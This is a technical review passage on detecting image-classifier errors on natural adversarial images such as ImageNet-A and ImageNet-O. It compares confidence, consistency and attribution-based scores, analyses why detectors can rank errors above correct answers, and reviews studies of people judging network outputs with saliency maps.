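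Experiments on ordinary ImageNet images show why a score that works well alone may add little to MSP. With ViT-B/16, measuring the distance to the predicted class instead of to all images raised the distance score's own AUROC by 5.6 points. Combining the score with MSP shrank that advantage to about 0.2 points, because MSP already contained most of the information that the comparison with the predicted class had added.

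CANARY's gains were larger on natural image shifts, such as ImageNet-A, than on artificial corruptions, and larger for networks whose MSP worked less well on ordinary images. To check that differences in architecture didn't cause the second pattern, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning. The version with an ordinary-image AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 points on average over the shifted sets, and the version with 0.865 gained 0.42 points. Both improvements are small, and two versions of one transformer are weak evidence for a rule about convolutional networks.

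Across five networks and 77 sets, CANARY's AUROC equalled or exceeded MSP's in 379 of 385 cases and was never more than 0.0002 lower. This is strong evidence that adding it does no harm on these data, but the evidence for a large benefit is much weaker. On two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the residual distance alone had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 for transformer features on ImageNet. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a photograph whose activations are typical of the wrong class.

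### Indirect evidence on attributions and stability

Neither of these comparisons includes attribution-based confidence or any other score computed from attributions. The closest evidence is from Li and colleagues, who examined Grad-CAM attribution maps for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A photographs. Grad-CAM combines the activation maps of a convolutional layer, weighting each by how strongly it affects the predicted class, and highlights the regions that contributed most.

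The network, a ResNeXt-50, classified 6 of the 100 photographs correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the area the map highlighted did not overlap the object. For the stingray that the network labeled a volcano, the map highlighted the surroundings. In a photograph of a lynx, a wooden bridge under the animal was important to the network's prediction.

A possible check, then, is to find the main object with a separate model and reject the prediction if the attributions lie elsewhere. This would miss the roughly 30% of errors in which the two areas overlapped. It could also reject correct predictions, because networks can use the background when they are right. Its false alarm rate is unknown, since Li and colleagues report no equivalent figure for correct answers, and six correct answers would have been too few to estimate it. Without that rate, the 70% figure cannot be converted into an AUROC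 or compared with MSP.

The only evidence from ImageNet-A on stability-based scores is individual examples. Hendrycks and colleagues show successive video frames of a swimming alligator in which the predicted class changes erratically between unrelated things. They also show a photograph that a network labels "banana" with high confidence but classifies correctly when the colours are modified. A consistency check could catch errors like these. However, the examples were picked to illustrate fragile predictions, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 7,500 photographs produce stable errors, or how often a correct answer would change under the same treatment.

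### ImageNet-O as a separate task

Every prediction on ImageNet-O is wrong because no available label fits, and the detector has to recognise that none fits. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well detectors do this using the AUPR, on which random guessing scores about 16.7%.

With MSP, ResNet-50 had an AUPR of 16.2%, slightly below guessing. This was expected, because the images had been selected for their high MSP on a ResNet-50. But networks not used in the selection had similar AUPRs, with 15.4% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 16.6% for the 16-layer VGG16. More accurate networks did better here too, but their AUPRs were still low, at 23.9% for Res2Net-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base.

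Hendrycks and colleagues then tried three alternatives to plain MSP:

- **A confidence branch.** They trained a ResNet from scratch with an additional output that estimates the network's confidence. Its AUPR was 14.3%, about two points below the MSP baseline.
- **The largest logit.** This changed the AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% on DenseNet-121, and from 20.5% to 20.6% on a ResNeXt-101. Over more than ten networks, it was slightly worse than MSP.
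- **Rotation prediction.** They also trained a ResNet-50 to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, a task that had helped to detect unfamiliar classes elsewhere. The AUPR stayed at 16.2%.

The confidence branch is the closest of the three to a learned self-assessment score, but its poor result does not measure how well it detects errors on ImageNet-A. The network with the branch classified only 0.35% of ImageNet-A correctly, or about 26 photographs, which would be too few for a useful ranking test anyway.

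Gorbett and Blanchard's MSP result on ImageNet-O looks better, with an AUROC of 0.656. Part of the difference may come from their comparison images, which were all ordinary photographs that the network had classified correctly. These tend to have a higher MSP than ordinary photographs in general. Their SVM reached 0.897, a much larger improvement than any of the alternatives achieved, but they trained it on other ImageNet-O images, so an operator who doesn't know which unfamiliar objects will turn up can't rely on the same gain.

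### Results by task

The AUROCs and AUPRs below are comparable only within the same task and study.

| Task | Study | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong answers, both from ImageNet-A | Shin and Kim | MSP, ASH, ReAct | AUROC 0.554, 0.563, 0.409 |
| Right against wrong answers, both from ImageNet-A | Shin and Kim | MSP combined with distance to the predicted class | Better than MSP on all five networks |
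| Rejecting low-confidence answers on ImageNet-A | Hendrycks and colleagues | MSP | At least three quarters of the most confident tenth wrong |
| ImageNet-A errors against correct ImageNet answers | Gorbett and Blanchard | MSP, SVM trained on ImageNet-A | AUROC 0.908, 0.940 |
| ImageNet-O against correct ImageNet answers | Gorbett and Blanchard | MSP, SVM trained on ImageNet-O | AUROC 0.656, 0.897 |
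| ImageNet-O against ordinary ImageNet images | Hendrycks and colleagues | MSP, confidence branch | AUPR 16.2%, 14.3% (guessing: 16.7%) |
| Location of attributions on ImageNet-A, not a detection test | Li and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Highlighted area missed the object in about 70% of errors |

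## Why a detector can rank errors above correct answers

ReAct's AUROC of 0.409 on ImageNet-A means that it usually gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. This result applies only to the errors in that test, and the same detector can still work well on other errors.

### A model with normal scores

Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation 1, and those of errors with mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation 1. The difference between a random correct score and a random wrong one is then normal with mean $\mu_c - \mu_e$ and variance 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

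$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_e}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A mean of 2 for correct answers and 0 for errors gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the errors' mean rises to 2.5 and the correct answers' mean stays at 2, the AUROC falls to 0.36. An operator with a threshold of 2 would then accept half of the correct answers and 69% of the errors. If the network was right on half of the images, only 42% of the accepted answers would be right.

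Most tests contain several kinds of error. The AUROC averages over all errors, so the total is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. If a share $q$ of the errors has the high mean of 2.5 and the rest have a mean of 0,

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.92\,(1-q) + 0.36\,q$$

When 10% of the errors are high-scoring, the total is still 0.87, and it falls to 0.5 only when about 75% are. A detector can therefore do well on an ordinary test set and still be worse than guessing on one group of errors.

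Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on the high-scoring errors from 0.36 to 0.64, but lower it on the other errors from 0.92 to 0.08. If 10% of errors were high-scoring, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.13. Reversal helps only if high-scoring errors make up more than about 75% of all errors, and an operator rarely knows their share. Reversing the score for only the high-scoring errors would require a way to recognise them, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve.

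### When repeated predictions add information

The clearest measurements of reversed ranking come from attacked images. Kalita and Singh obtained some of them while studying whether repeating a prediction on slightly altered copies of an image reveals anything about its correctness that the original output doesn't. They make six copies, by rotating the image by 2 degrees, raising its brightness by 10%, raising its contrast by 10%, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly and compressing it as a JPEG. Label stability $S$ is the share of copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation $D$ is the average absolute change in the MSP. The consistency score gives both equal weight:

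$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

If five of the six copies keep the label and the MSP changes by 0.1 on average, $C$ is (0.83 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.87.

Their theory starts from the margin $\gamma$, the distance between the highest and second-highest logits. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits when the network processes an altered copy. The label can change only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

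With a margin of 3, for example, the label can't change unless the length of $\Delta$ is at least 2.12. The shortest $\Delta$ that closes the margin lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5. Whether the label changes therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move.

Consistency can therefore add information only through how the logits move. If the logits tend to move in the same way for correctly and wrongly classified images that have the same original logits, no score built from the logits and the two consistency measures can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone. MSP may be worse than that best score, so consistency could still beat it in practice.

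The detector did not rank ordinary errors above correct answers. The first two rows of the table give average AUROCs on small photographs, scenes and retinal scans, and the other rows give average AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | MSP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Three vision transformers with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
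| Fourteen networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied networks with a new final layer | 0.865 | 0.778 |

Kalita and Singh also tested the theory's condition directly by grouping images with similar margins and checking whether the logits of wrong answers moved further than those of right ones. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using the altered copies took 8 to 15 times as much computing time as a single prediction, but mostly gave the same information as the margin. Averaging the predictions over flipped and shifted copies worked better, with an AUROC of 0.939 on the networks trained on CIFAR-10. That method uses the copies to improve the estimate of the class probabilities, not to measure how much the copies' predictions differ.

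The inequality also gives a guarantee of stability that takes little compute. A new image gets a certificate if its margin exceeds a threshold, which is set so that $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest movement of the logits stays below it for about 95% of a set of unlabelled images. On similar data, the chance that an image gets a certificate and its predicted label then changes is at most 5%, and none of 84 runs exceeded this limit. On average, 23% of the images got a certificate, and the network was right on 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. But the certificate covers only stability, so a wrong answer with a large enough margin also gets one.

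Consistency helped when noise had inflated the network's confidence. On four kinds of noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Here two images with the same logits can respond differently, as the theory requires.

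### Reversed ranking on attacked images

Kalita and Singh then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack images on the 14 networks trained only on CIFAR-10. They had predicted that consistency would beat MSP. The columns show the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the figures are AUROCs for telling unaltered images from attacked ones.

| Score | Change of 2 | Change of 4 | Change of 8 |
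|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The last row shows how far the activations before the final layer move when the image undergoes the same six changes. This measure did better than consistency at every attack strength, probably because activations can move a long way before the label changes. Consistency became less effective as the attack got stronger, perhaps because a stronger attack moves the image further past the boundary between classes and makes the wrong label more stable.

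These AUROCs compare two kinds of image, but the results were similar when the task was to separate correct answers from errors. When unaltered images were pooled with those that had a permitted change of 2, MSP had an AUROC of 0.32, meaning it usually ranked errors above correct answers, while consistency had an AUROC of 0.87.

Reversing the MSP ranking at the largest permitted change would give 0.977, higher than any value in the table. The logits therefore contained plenty of information about the attack, but confidence tended to be higher on the attacked images, while the detector relies on it being lower. On ordinary errors, the same reversal would lower the result from 0.920 to 0.080.

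The experiment shows that ranking far below chance can occur in convolutional networks, and the cause in this case is fairly clear. Like BIM, PGD tends to keep raising the probability of a wrong class after the label has changed. Natural adversarial images don't go through this process. MSP also didn't rank far below chance on ImageNet-A, where its AUROC was slightly above 0.5 even when all the answers came from that set. Explaining reversed ranking on natural images therefore requires separate evidence.

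### Selection of confident errors

How a researcher selects images can reverse the ranking. In the normal model, suppose errors have a mean score of 0 and a researcher collects only those that score above 2, about 2.3% of them. Every collected error outranks at least half of the correct answers, so the AUROC must be below 0.5. It is 0.36, with the same network and detector.

ImageNet-O was built in this way, and the well-documented effect on MSP extends beyond the ResNet-50 that selected the images. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of places before training it on ImageNet, its AUPR on ImageNet-O was 14.9%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

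This explanation is much weaker for ImageNet-A, because the filter did not require a confident wrong answer and MSP tended to be lower on the errors than on correctly classified ordinary photographs.

### Backgrounds and textures that match the wrong class

A photograph can contain real evidence for the wrong class. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described networks that associate snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and wood with nails. They also saw networks confuse metal with sundials, and thin radiating lines with harvestmen, which are long-legged arachnids. They made these observations by inspecting images and did not test them by changing one feature at a time.

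Cropping tests the effect of clutter more directly. In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) cropped 393 ImageNet-A images from 11 classes by hand to the object of interest. Before cropping, ten networks averaged about 5% accuracy on these classes. Afterwards, accuracy rose in all 11 classes, even though the cropped images had low resolution. Borji concluded that clutter partly caused the low accuracy.

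Li and colleagues obtained a similar result on a larger set. They removed images with very small objects and clipped part of the background from the remaining 3,286. Most networks did better on the clipped versions than on the originals. The mistakes that remained looked much like those on ImageNet-A, apart from the ones caused by background cues, so the background can't explain every error.

Both experiments change more than the background. Cropping also enlarges the object, moves it towards the centre and removes competing objects. In addition, the photographs are in ImageNet-A because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so almost any substantial change gives a network another chance to classify them correctly. Cropping ordinary misclassified photographs in the same way would help show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

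*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on ordinary ImageNet photographs that better isolates the effect of the background. The researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto randomly selected backgrounds, and one network labelled a jaybird on a beach as a sea lion. They chose this example because the network failed and their own method succeeded, so it shows that a background can lead to a wrong label but not how often this happens.

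All three studies measured accuracy, whereas a reversed ranking depends on the confidence scores. A misleading background could raise the MSP by providing strong evidence for a single wrong class, or lower it by splitting the probability between that class and the object's. The effect of the surroundings on accuracy is therefore well supported, but their role in reversing a ranking is a conjecture. One could test it by placing the same objects on several backgrounds and checking whether wrong answers on misleading backgrounds receive higher scores than the right answers.

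### Stable errors from uneven training data

Kalita and Singh used retinal scans to test one cause of stable errors on unaltered images, uneven class sizes in the training data. In that data, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes. A ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

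They then created the same imbalance in CIFAR-10 by keeping only 2% of the training pictures of birds and cats. The network's accuracy on those two classes fell from 77% to 9%, but label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. On the retinal scans, adjusting the outputs for class frequency closed about 40% of the gap between average consistency and accuracy, so the imbalance explains part of the problem.

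Even so, both scores usually ranked correct answers above errors on the retinal scans, with an average AUROC across the four convolutional networks of 0.778 for MSP and 0.693 for consistency. Stable errors lower a consistency score's AUROC, but it falls below 0.5 only if the errors are more consistent, on average, than the correct answers.

### Softmax saturation

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a softmax probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the top logit is about 17 above the next one and the other classes contribute almost nothing. Raising the top logit further then does not change the MSP.

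Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, demonstrated this with three attacked versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. A ResNet-50 labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for a genuine photograph in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

A detector that examines the logits can catch such images. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a limit for each class from the top logits of correctly classified training images. If $Q_3$ is the 75th percentile and IQR the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the detector flags any image whose top logit exceeds

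$$Q_3 + k \cdot \text{IQR}$$

With $k = 3$ and a ResNet-50, the method wrongly flagged 0.009% of genuine images. It works because the logits of attacked images are far outside the normal range, where those of an unaltered photograph are not expected to fall.

Saturation can hide useful differences, but it can't reverse the order of two predictions. Rounding turns some ordered pairs into ties, and if every score became 1, the AUROC would be 0.5. The AUROC falls below 0.5 only if errors score higher than correct answers in more pairs than they score lower.

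The energy score's results in the attack experiments support this. The score is computed from the logits and doesn't saturate at 1, but its AUROCs were almost identical to MSP's. The attack had therefore reversed the order of the logits. On ImageNet-A, the largest logit and the energy score did slightly worse than MSP. Saturation is a demonstrated weakness of softmax on heavily attacked images, but these results make it an unlikely cause of reversed ranking on natural ones.

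### Detectors trained only on ordinary errors

A detector can learn a rule that holds for the errors it has seen but fails on others. Suppose a network's activations add up to 10 on average for correct answers and 7 for the errors in the detector's training data. The detector could learn to treat a high total as a sign of a correct answer. Now suppose errors on cluttered photographs average 12, because more things in the picture activate the units. The detector will tend to rank these errors above correct answers.

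The numbers are invented, but Kalita and Singh observed a milder version of the problem. They trained a statistical model to combine consistency with the usual confidence scores. On noisy pictures, adding consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 if the model had trained on the same kind of noise. The gain was only 0.009 if it had trained on unaltered pictures, and 0.002 if it had trained on every family of distortion except noise. On blurred pictures, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046 if blur was missing from the training data.

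Training on the wrong errors can therefore remove an advantage or turn it into a loss. These losses were much too small to take a good detector below chance, and it remains a conjecture that such training could cause a full reversal on natural adversarial images. It also can't explain ReAct's result, because ReAct doesn't learn from labelled errors.

### Correct answers and errors from different sources

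If the correct answers come from one collection and the errors from another, the AUROC also reflects every other difference between the two collections. Hendrycks and colleagues compared ImageNet-A with ordinary ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the activations of a standard network differ between two collections. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation set.

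Such differences may be why MSP detected ImageNet-A errors so much better when the correct answers came from ordinary photographs. They can also make a detector rank errors above correct answers. In the normal model, if correct answers score an average of one point higher than errors within each of two collections, the AUROC is 0.76 in both. If every score in the second collection is then raised by three points, comparing correct answers from the first with errors from the second gives an AUROC of 0.08.

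Kalita and Singh let the attacker aim for wrong labels that were also stable. With a permitted pixel change of 4 and the heaviest weight on stability, the consistency score separated unaltered from attacked images with an AUROC of only 0.09. But among the attacked images alone, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86. Only 6% of the attacks changed the label, so most of the images that evaded the detector probably still had the right one.

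A difference between collections doesn't explain every reversal. Under an ordinary PGD attack of the same strength, MSP's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.10 among the attacked images alone. However, 98% of the attacks succeeded, so there were few correct answers to compare.

It doesn't explain ReAct's 0.409 either, at least not in this simple form, because both groups of answers came from ImageNet-A. Capping large activations may lower the scores of correct answers more than those of errors, which could happen if the network recognises difficult objects from a few strong activations. The mix of pictures in ImageNet-A could also reverse the ranking. If a network was mostly right on animals and mostly wrong on household objects, and the objects generally scored higher, errors could rank above correct answers overall even if the score ranked them properly within each group.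 Both explanations are conjectures. Computing the AUROC separately for each class would test the second.

### Confidence of adversarially trained networks

If high confidence in wrong answers causes reversed rankings, training a network to be less confident might seem to be the solution. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 networks trained to resist attacks with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. They defined overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers:

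$$o = \mathbb{E}[\text{MSP} \mid \hat{Y} \neq Y]$$

The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. On images attacked with PGD, the ordinary CIFAR networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, which agrees with the reversal that Kalita and Singh measured. The adversarially trained networks' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

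On unaltered CIFAR pictures, however, the two kinds of network detected their errors about equally well. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, an ordinary network did best, although the comparison included only a few networks. Lower confidence doesn't by itself improve the ranking, since halving every score would reduce overconfidence but leave the AUROC unchanged.

The advantage of the adversarially trained networks also depended on the attack. Grabinski and colleagues tried Squares, which alters an image at random until the label changes and doesn't use the network's gradients. The ordinary networks detected the resulting errors almost as well as the adversarially trained ones. The researchers suspect that adversarial training adapts a network to the kind of attack used in training.

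Natural adversarial images contain no computed attack, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit from adversarial training on them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 1.68% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They did not report whether the adversarially trained network's confidence was any better at ranking its few correct answers above its errors.

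## Studies in which people judge the network's answers

The scores so far reduce a network's internal evidence to one number. An operator could instead show that evidence to a person, who can also look at the photograph. None of the experiments below gives people and a formula the same evidence about the same natural adversarial images, so we can't say for certain which uses it better. But the experiments show which errors people catch, and whether the network's evidence helps people catch them.

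### Predicting a ResNet-50's answers

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people to predict how a ResNet-50 would label 89 photographs. Each trial offered two labels. If the network was wrong, these were its label and the correct one, such as "breastplate" and "accordion". If it was right, they were its label and the class most easily confused with it. Of the 89 photographs, the network misclassified 30 from ImageNet-A and 29 from ImageNet, and correctly classified the other 30, also from ImageNet.

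Folke and colleagues assigned 40 people to each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, examples, or both. A saliency map displays attributions by highlighting parts of the image. They made each map by averaging 1,000 random masks, weighting each mask by the probability the network gave its chosen class with that mask applied to the image. The examples were four pictures, two for each label, from which a simplified copy of the network could learn to give the original network's answer.

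The paper reports its results as log-odds. The table converts them into estimated percentages of correct predictions for a typical participant.

| Explanation | ImageNet-A errors | Ordinary errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

When the network was wrong and people saw no explanation, they expected it to choose the correct label about three times in four. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* had found the same tendency and attributed it to people projecting their own beliefs onto the classifier.

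On ImageNet-A, maps improved predictions by 23 percentage points and examples by 10. The two together did slightly worse than maps alone. The paper describes the benefit of maps as about four times that of examples, but its coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, give a ratio of about 2.2.

Examples helped people predict more of the network's errors, but also led them to predict more errors where the network was right. For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUROC is the average of the accuracies on errors and on correct answers. For ImageNet-A errors compared with correct answers, it is 0.62 without an explanation, 0.72 with maps, 0.62 with examples and 0.67 with both. Examples therefore did not make people better at telling errors from correct answers.

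Gorbett and Blanchard compared the same two kinds of image and found that MSP had an AUROC of 0.908. If the scores were normally distributed, one threshold would classify about 83% of each group correctly. That is better than people did with maps, but the comparison is rough because the photographs were different and Folke's participants saw neither the network's confidence nor its label.

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) repeated the comparison between maps and no explanation in a preregistered study with 46 and 41 people. Maps improved predictions by 14 points when the network was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. Maps worsened predictions on 33 of the 89 images.

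The standard deviation of a map's effect across images was 17 points. With 30 images, that gives a standard error of about 3 points, so an unusual choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain on ImageNet-A. Such a choice could explain why the gain on ordinary errors was smaller, at 16 points. Folke and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but Yang and colleagues saw no clear distinction between the two kinds of error in pilot work.

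### A person's independent reading

Folke's participants could usually see what a photograph showed, but had to guess the network's answer. An operator would normally see that answer, and anyone who recognises an accordion in the photograph can reject "breastplate" without a map. A person can do this even when the photograph's activations are typical of the wrong class, because they recognise the object independently of the network, which a self-assessment score cannot do.

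Li and colleagues measured how well people classify natural adversarial images. They trained four volunteers on the 200 classes, and two passed a qualifying test. Those two labelled 600 cropped ImageNet-A photographs, all from a set on which a ResNet-50 scores 0%. They got 79.5% and 76.7% right, and at least one of them was right on 92%. Checking a proposed label should be easier than choosing among 200, but two volunteers failed the qualifying test, which shows that people need to know the classes.

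Yang and colleagues also proposed a theory of how people combine their own reading with a map. People start with an expectation about the network's label, then compare the map with the area they would have highlighted for each label themselves:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \text{sim}(e, e_c)\right)\right]$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of people who expect label $c$ for image $x$ before they see the map $e$, $e_c$ is the area that other participants outlined for that label, $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between $e$ and $e_c$, and $\lambda$ is a constant fitted to the data.

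In an invented example, 75% of people expect the label "lynx" and the rest expect "park bench". The map highlights a wooden bridge, so its similarity is 0.2 to the area for "lynx" and 0.8 to the area for "park bench". With $\lambda = 3$, the share expecting "lynx" falls to 33%. If the map highlights the animal instead and the similarities are reversed, the share rises to 95%, regardless of the network's answer. Across the 89 images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's responses.

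People should therefore find an error easier to spot when the explanation map highlights something odd, and harder when it highlights the object. The map could falsely reassure them in the roughly 30% of ImageNet-A errors where Li and colleagues found that the highlighted area overlapped the object. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes attacked images whose wrong labels people accepted when shown the explanation but mostly rejected when shown the whole image.

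### The same kind of check as a formula

A formula can also check whether a saliency map highlights the expected area. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tried this on chest X-rays by dividing the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 80% of the attribution falls in a chest that covers half the image, the score is 1.6.

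At the hospital that supplied the convolutional network's training data, this map score had an AUROC of 0.484 for separating the network's correct reports of disease from its false ones. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold, had an AUROC of 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the map score's AUROC was higher, at 0.618, but still below the 0.685 for confidence.

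Adding the map score to a confidence-based detector fitted at the first hospital lowered its AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023. At a given level of confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the first hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

Chapagai and colleagues did not test people, so these results don't show that a person would do better with the same maps. Their formula checks only whether the attribution lies in the chest, while a radiologist could check whether it lies on the reported disease.

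### People compared with a confidence threshold

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. The ImageNet experiment had 161 participants in five groups. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, and the fifth saw the three training images from the predicted class with activations most similar to the photograph's.

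Softmax thresholding, the comparison with no person involved, accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 and gave the right decision on 80.79% of images. Nguyen and colleagues chose that threshold using the same images, but this can hardly have inflated the result, because there were about 50,000 images and only 19 candidate thresholds. They estimated that people who saw only the confidence were 84.79% accurate, and that those who also saw a heatmap were up to 88.77% accurate.

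However, these figures cover different images. The threshold's accuracy is for the whole validation set, while the human estimates leave out images with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues divided the remaining images into three groups:

| Group | Contents | Share of images | Threshold's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct at 0.8 or above, wrong below 0.3 | 75.2% | 100% |
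| Medium | Any answer from 0.4 to 0.6 | 17.3% | About 56% |
| Hard | Wrong at 0.8 or above, correct below 0.3 | 7.5% | 0% |

The first and last accuracies follow from the definitions, and the middle one follows from the accuracies the paper lists for neighbouring thresholds. Combining the three gives the threshold an accuracy of about 85% on the images used for the human estimates. People who saw only the confidence therefore did no better than the threshold, and the best heatmap group's lead shrinks from eight points to about four.

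Nearly all of that lead came from people accepting more of the easy correct labels, which are by far the most common kind. They accepted 98% of these with Grad-CAM heatmaps, compared with 92% when they saw only the confidence. The heatmaps also had little to do with the classifier's internal evidence. One of the three kinds came from a separate model that highlights the main object, and Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the two attribution methods.

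People caught some of the errors that the network made with a confidence of at least 0.8, all of which the threshold accepts. They rejected 43% of these errors when they saw only the confidence, 40% with Grad-CAM and 45% with similar training images. Each figure is based on about 100 answers and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences are too small to show which kind of help was best. The group without a map or examples most likely caught errors because they could see that the label didn't fit the image.

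Across unaltered and attacked images together, people averaged 76.1% accuracy with similar training images and 72.6% with Grad-CAM. The choice of examples also affected people's judgments in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025). They rated wrong answers lower for correctness when they saw feature-guided examples instead of ordinary nearest neighbours (2.49 against 2.83). Their ratings of correct answers barely changed.

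A second experiment used 120 breeds of dog. Most participants couldn't tell the breeds apart, so their own reading of an image was of little help in judging the network's answer. The threshold got 81.14% of decisions right, and only the group with similar training images did better, at 82.88%. Restricting the threshold to the images used for the human estimates raises its accuracy to about 85% here as well, which is higher than any group's.

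Nguyen and colleagues took the hard images from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, not ImageNet-A, and defined them by confidence. They state that they did not study natural adversarial images. Some of the hard images could reasonably belong to several classes, which makes an "error" difficult to spot. The classes in ImageNet-A were chosen to make confusions obvious, so people might catch more errors there, but this experiment didn't test that.

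Maps helped people recognise the network's errors in Folke's experiment and its correct answers in Nguyen's. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, found a similar split. Saliency maps usually helped only on the classifier's wrong answers when people had to predict or assess its behaviour, and only on its correct answers when they had to classify the image with its help. Many studies found that maps did not help or made people perform worse.

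### A learned score that decides when to ask for help

A classifier can also use a score to choose which images a person should look at. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of an image classifier that could ask for help. One decided when to ask using its softmax probability, and the other used a score from a small network trained on right-or-wrong labels. Both versions classified 80% of the images correctly.

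Eight people took part in each of two rounds, and each person used both versions, with 50 images per version. For each image, participants saw whether the classifier had issued a request for help and had five seconds to decide whether to take over. They saw the classifier's label only after deciding, so they couldn't first compare it with their own reading of the image, and the experiment mainly tests how useful the requests were.

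| First round, average per participant | Softmax probability | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants also reported about 34% more trust in the version with the learned score. The accuracy gain is largely the same result as the fall in uncorrected errors, since 2.37 errors in 50 images leave about 95% correct. In the second round, a trained model used a prediction of the participant's trust to decide when to request help. Trust was about 52% higher with the learned score, and reliance and team accuracy improved again.

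Part of the learned score's advantage may come from the threshold. Both versions started the first round by asking for help whenever their confidence was below 50%. The threshold then moved by five points each time the participant ignored a request or took over without being asked. Softmax probabilities are often high even for wrong answers, so 50% was probably too low a starting threshold for them. A softmax threshold tuned in advance might have closed some of the gap, but Warmsley and colleagues did not test one.

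Warmsley and colleagues hand-picked images from STL-10 that had high contrast and a single clear object. This excluded much of the clutter and many of the small objects that make ImageNet-A difficult for networks. The experiment shows that a learned score can be useful on ordinary errors, but not that it would detect errors on natural adversarial images.

Eight people are enough to establish a large effect when each of them tries both versions. The reported p-value of 0.0002 for trust implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 23% to 45% around the 34% increase. A sample this small can't reliably detect modest effects or show how effects vary between people. All 16 participants were HRL engineers and scientists with experience of AI, so the results may not carry over to other operators.
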